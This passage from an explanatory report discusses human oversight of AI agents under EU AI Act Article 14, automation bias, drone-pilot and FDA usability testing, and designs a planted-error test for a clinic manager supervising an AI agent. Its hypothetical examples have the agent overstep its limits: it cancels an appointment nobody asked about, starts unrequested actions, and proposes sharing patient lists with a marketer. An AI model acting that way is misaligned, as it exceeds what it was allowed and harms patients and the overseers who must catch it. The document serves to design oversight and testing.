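Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, as far as Laux and Ruschemeier know. It requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias, but does not directly require them to reduce it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that providers must still take measures that actually reduce the bias, because the same article requires oversight to be effective. On their reading, adding a line to the manual such as "Users may rely too much on this system" would not fulfill the duty.

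They also object to how responsibility is divided. Automation bias depends partly on the screen and the instructions, which the provider controls, but also on workload, fatigue and training, which the deployer controls. Article 14 places the duty concerning this bias only on the provider. Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 26(2) implies a similar duty for deployers, but the text does not state one. At the clinic, even if the supplier designed an excellent screen, the owner could increase the manager's workload by doubling the phone calls the manager answers.

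Enforcement would be difficult too. If the manager approves a harmful email, she may have trusted the agent too much, but she may also have misread a name or been interrupted. One decision rarely shows which, so a court would probably need an expert to examine the working conditions and a longer record of her decisions, including how quickly she made them. Sometimes people disagree about the correct answer, for example about whether a selection of job applicants was fair.

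Laux and Ruschemeier make a legal argument and ran no experiment of their own. The experiments support part of it, since people still followed wrong advice after Skitka's short lesson on automation bias, and so did physicians after their 20-hour course. Awareness probably helps, but an overseer who can define automation bias may still be strongly affected by it.

Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the best remedy for automation bias could be to test how prone a particular oversight arrangement is to it, though they expect little appetite for requiring such costly tests in every case. The technical standards could instead refer to the current state of research. They also warn that measures against the bias can go too far, leading people to reject sound output and lose the benefit of the system. Any test of an overseer therefore has to include correct AI output as well as errors.

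### Drone pilots

Aviation authorities test lay drone operators. A modern drone holds its position and can often fly home by itself, so its pilot spends much of the time supervising automation, although the drone is not an AI agent. The table gives the rules as of 2025.

| Test | Who takes it | Main content | Questions and pass mark | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUST (US) | Anyone flying for recreation | Basic safety rules and where flying is allowed | 23; candidates correct wrong answers until all are right | None |
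| Part 107 (US) | Anyone flying a small drone for work | Airspace, weather, loading, emergencies, radio, decision-making | 60; 70% | Free online training every two years |
| A1/A3 (EU) | Pilots of most drones of 250 grams or more in the low-risk category | Air safety, airspace, human limits, operating procedures, privacy, insurance | 40; 75% | Every five years |
| A2 (EU) | Pilots who fly drones of up to 4 kg fairly close to people | Weather, flight performance, reducing the risk to people on the ground | 30 more; 75% | Every five years |

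The EU matches the test for drone pilots to the harm a mistake could do. The pilot of a drone that weighs less than 250 grams usually only has to read the manual. Flying a heavier drone requires the A1/A3 test, and flying it closer to people can require the A2 test as well. The US distinguishes mainly by purpose, so two flights that could do the same damage can require different tests. Photographing a field for pleasure requires TRUST, while photographing it with the same drone for a customer requires the much harder Part 107 examination.

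TRUST is closer to a lesson than an examination, because nobody who finishes it can fail. That isn't necessarily a weakness, since everyone who finishes has seen the right answers, but the test cannot identify a person who should not fly.

The pass marks are hard to interpret as measures of safety. The Part 107 pass mark is 70%, so a candidate can get 18 of the 60 questions wrong, possibly including every question on weather. None of the four tests requires the candidate to fly in front of an examiner, so a pass shows only what they knew on the day. A2 candidates have to practise beforehand, but they only declare that they have done so.

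The pass marks are also not evidence that the tests prevent accidents. Comparing accident numbers before and after a test became compulsory would not settle this, because the number of drones and their built-in safeguards were changing at the same time. A convincing study would compare similar pilots flying similar drones, where only some of the pilots had taken the test.

The clinic can still borrow the practice of matching the test to the risk. While the agent only drafts emails and proposes orders, a quiz may be enough if the manager corrects her answers until all are right. Before the agent sends messages and moves appointments by itself, she should show that she can find its mistakes and stop it. No test is strict enough to cover the risk of an email to all 1,900 patients, so the clinic should cap mailings instead.

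### Testing the product on lay users

Regulators of medical devices often expect manufacturers to design for ordinary users, rather than expecting users to prove their competence. If ordinary people misuse an injector for emergency adrenaline, the manufacturer may have to change the injector. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls the final check human factors validation. The manufacturer recruits people who resemble the real users and gives them the finished product, with its label and only the training that a buyer would get. The participants work without help, under realistic conditions, on the critical tasks, which are those where a mistake could cause serious harm.

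The FDA recommends testing a device with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. For an injector, patients and school staff might be two groups, because they differ in what they know and when they would use it. The test has no general pass mark. The manufacturer has to find out why each serious mistake happened, often by asking the person afterwards, and improve the design or justify the risk that remains.

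Fifteen people are enough to reveal common mistakes. If a proportion *p* of all users would make a certain mistake, the probability that at least one of *n* participants makes it is:

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

This gives 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%, for a mistake that 10% of users would make, and 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%, for one that 5% would make.

| Users who would make the mistake | Chance of seeing it at least once among 15 people | People needed for a 95% chance |
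|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | 14 |
| 10% | 79% | 29 |
| 5% | 54% | 59 |
| 1% | 14% | 299 |

A validation test can therefore easily miss a mistake that matters. If 5% of an injector's 100,000 users would hold it upside down, that is 5,000 people, yet nearly half of 15-person tests would not reveal the problem. Even if none of the 15 participants makes a particular mistake, up to 18% of users might still make it, at 95% confidence. The interviews partly compensate for this, because a participant who nearly held the injector upside down can explain what was confusing about it.

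The method would suit the clinic's alarm for the three moved patients. The agent's supplier could recruit 15 front-desk workers from different clinics, interrupt them with a telephone call and see whether they press "Hold texts" before the deadline. If three of them press "Send them anyway", the supplier should change the screen, because otherwise every customer would have to train its staff to avoid the same mistake. A supplier with thousands of customers could afford this test, unlike a single clinic. Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively, but it does not specify such a trial.

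Product testing has two limits here. An agent may behave differently after an update, unlike an injector, which stays the same after validation, so the supplier would have to repeat the test tasks that the update affects. Testing with 15 front-desk workers can show whether the alarm is clear, but not whether this manager would notice a wrong price in an email from her own clinic.

### A pass test for the office manager

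The clinic can test that directly by planting errors. The manager takes the two-part test below on the practice system some days after her half-day session.

Three times in the first part, the agent starts doing something she did not ask for, and she has to stop it using the stop-and-recover page. In one of the three, the green box does not appear, and she should ring the helpline instead of going on. She must get all three right, because she has the page in front of her and the steps do not depend on judgement.

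In the second part, she reviews 120 bookings, emails and proposals. Twenty contain errors, of four kinds.

| Kind of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong booking that sets off no alarm | 5 | A cleaning on the hygienist's day off |
| Wrong email | 5 | A reply that quotes last year's price |
| Overreach in the record of changes | 5 | The agent confirmed one appointment, as asked, and cancelled the patient's next one |
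| Bad proposal with a plausible reason | 5 | A request to share the patient list with a marketing firm "to improve reminders" |

The other 100 items are correct. Without them, she could find all 20 errors by rejecting everything, which is the overcorrection Laux and Ruschemeier warn about. She may reject at most five correct items. At half a minute per item, the review takes an hour, so she should have a break in the middle.

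The trainer should take the planted errors from the clinic's record of real mistakes where possible, and not reuse any used in training. The dentist or another experienced colleague needs to confirm that each planted error is wrong and that the other items are right.

#### What a perfect score shows

Suppose she finds all 20 errors. Her true miss rate, the proportion of such errors that she would miss in the long run, could still be well above zero. If it is *m*, her chance of finding all 20 is (1 − *m*)²⁰. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, set that chance to 5%:

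*(1 − m)²⁰ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14*

At 95% confidence, she might therefore miss up to about 14% of errors, because someone with that miss rate would still get a perfect score one time in twenty. In the earlier calculation, the agent took ten harmful actions in four weeks. A manager who missed 14% of them would overlook one or two, even if she checked everything as carefully as she did in the test.

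A perfect score is also a harsh requirement, as the table shows.

| Errors she must find to pass | Highest miss rate compatible with just passing | Chance of passing if she misses 5% | Chance of passing if she misses 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 14% | 36% | 1% |
| 19 of 20 | 22% | 74% | 7% |
| 18 of 20 | 28% | 92% | 21% |
| 14 of 20 | 51% | almost 100% | 91% |

A pass mark of 20 out of 20 would fail almost two thirds of the people who miss only 5% of errors, while the 70% pass mark of the Part 107 examination would pass nine out of ten people who miss 20%. A reasonable compromise is to allow one miss, provided that the missed error could not have hurt a patient. The clinic must judge whether failing a competent person or passing an incompetent one would do more harm. A clinic with few other safeguards should be stricter.

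Including more errors in the test would give a more precise result, but the test would quickly become impractical. To show with the same confidence that she misses no more than 5%, she would have to find 59 out of 59. The result for each kind of error is much less precise than the overall result. If she finds all five wrong emails, her miss rate for emails could still be as high as 45%.

The calculation assumes that the errors are equally hard to find and that missing one does not make the manager more likely to miss another. Neither assumption holds for real errors. A manager who doesn't know the new price list may miss every wrong price and nothing else, so the trainer should look at which errors she missed as well as how many.

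Retakes weaken the test. Someone who misses 10% of errors has a 12% chance of a perfect score on the first attempt, but a 32% chance of at least one perfect score in three attempts. If the manager fails, she should practise on the kinds of error she missed and then take a test with new errors. The owner should record every attempt.

#### What the test leaves out

In the test, one item in six is wrong, and the supervisor knows that somebody is checking. At work, about one action in 200 is harmful, so she would have to review about 4,000 actions, or eight weeks of the agent's work, to see 20 harmful ones. The test can show that she recognises errors when she looks for them, but not that she will keep looking during routine work, when errors are rare.

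The monthly planted fault proposed earlier better measures her miss rate under working conditions, because she does not know when it will come. By the same arithmetic, if she finds 20 in a row, her miss rate is probably below 14%, but that takes 20 months, and the agent, the price list or the manager may have changed by then. The clinic needs the pass test to decide whether she can start work, and the planted faults to check whether she can continue.

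Article 4 does not require the clinic to do any of this. But if a patient is harmed and someone asks how the clinic prepared its staff, a dated list of the planted errors she found and missed will be more informative than a certificate of attendance.
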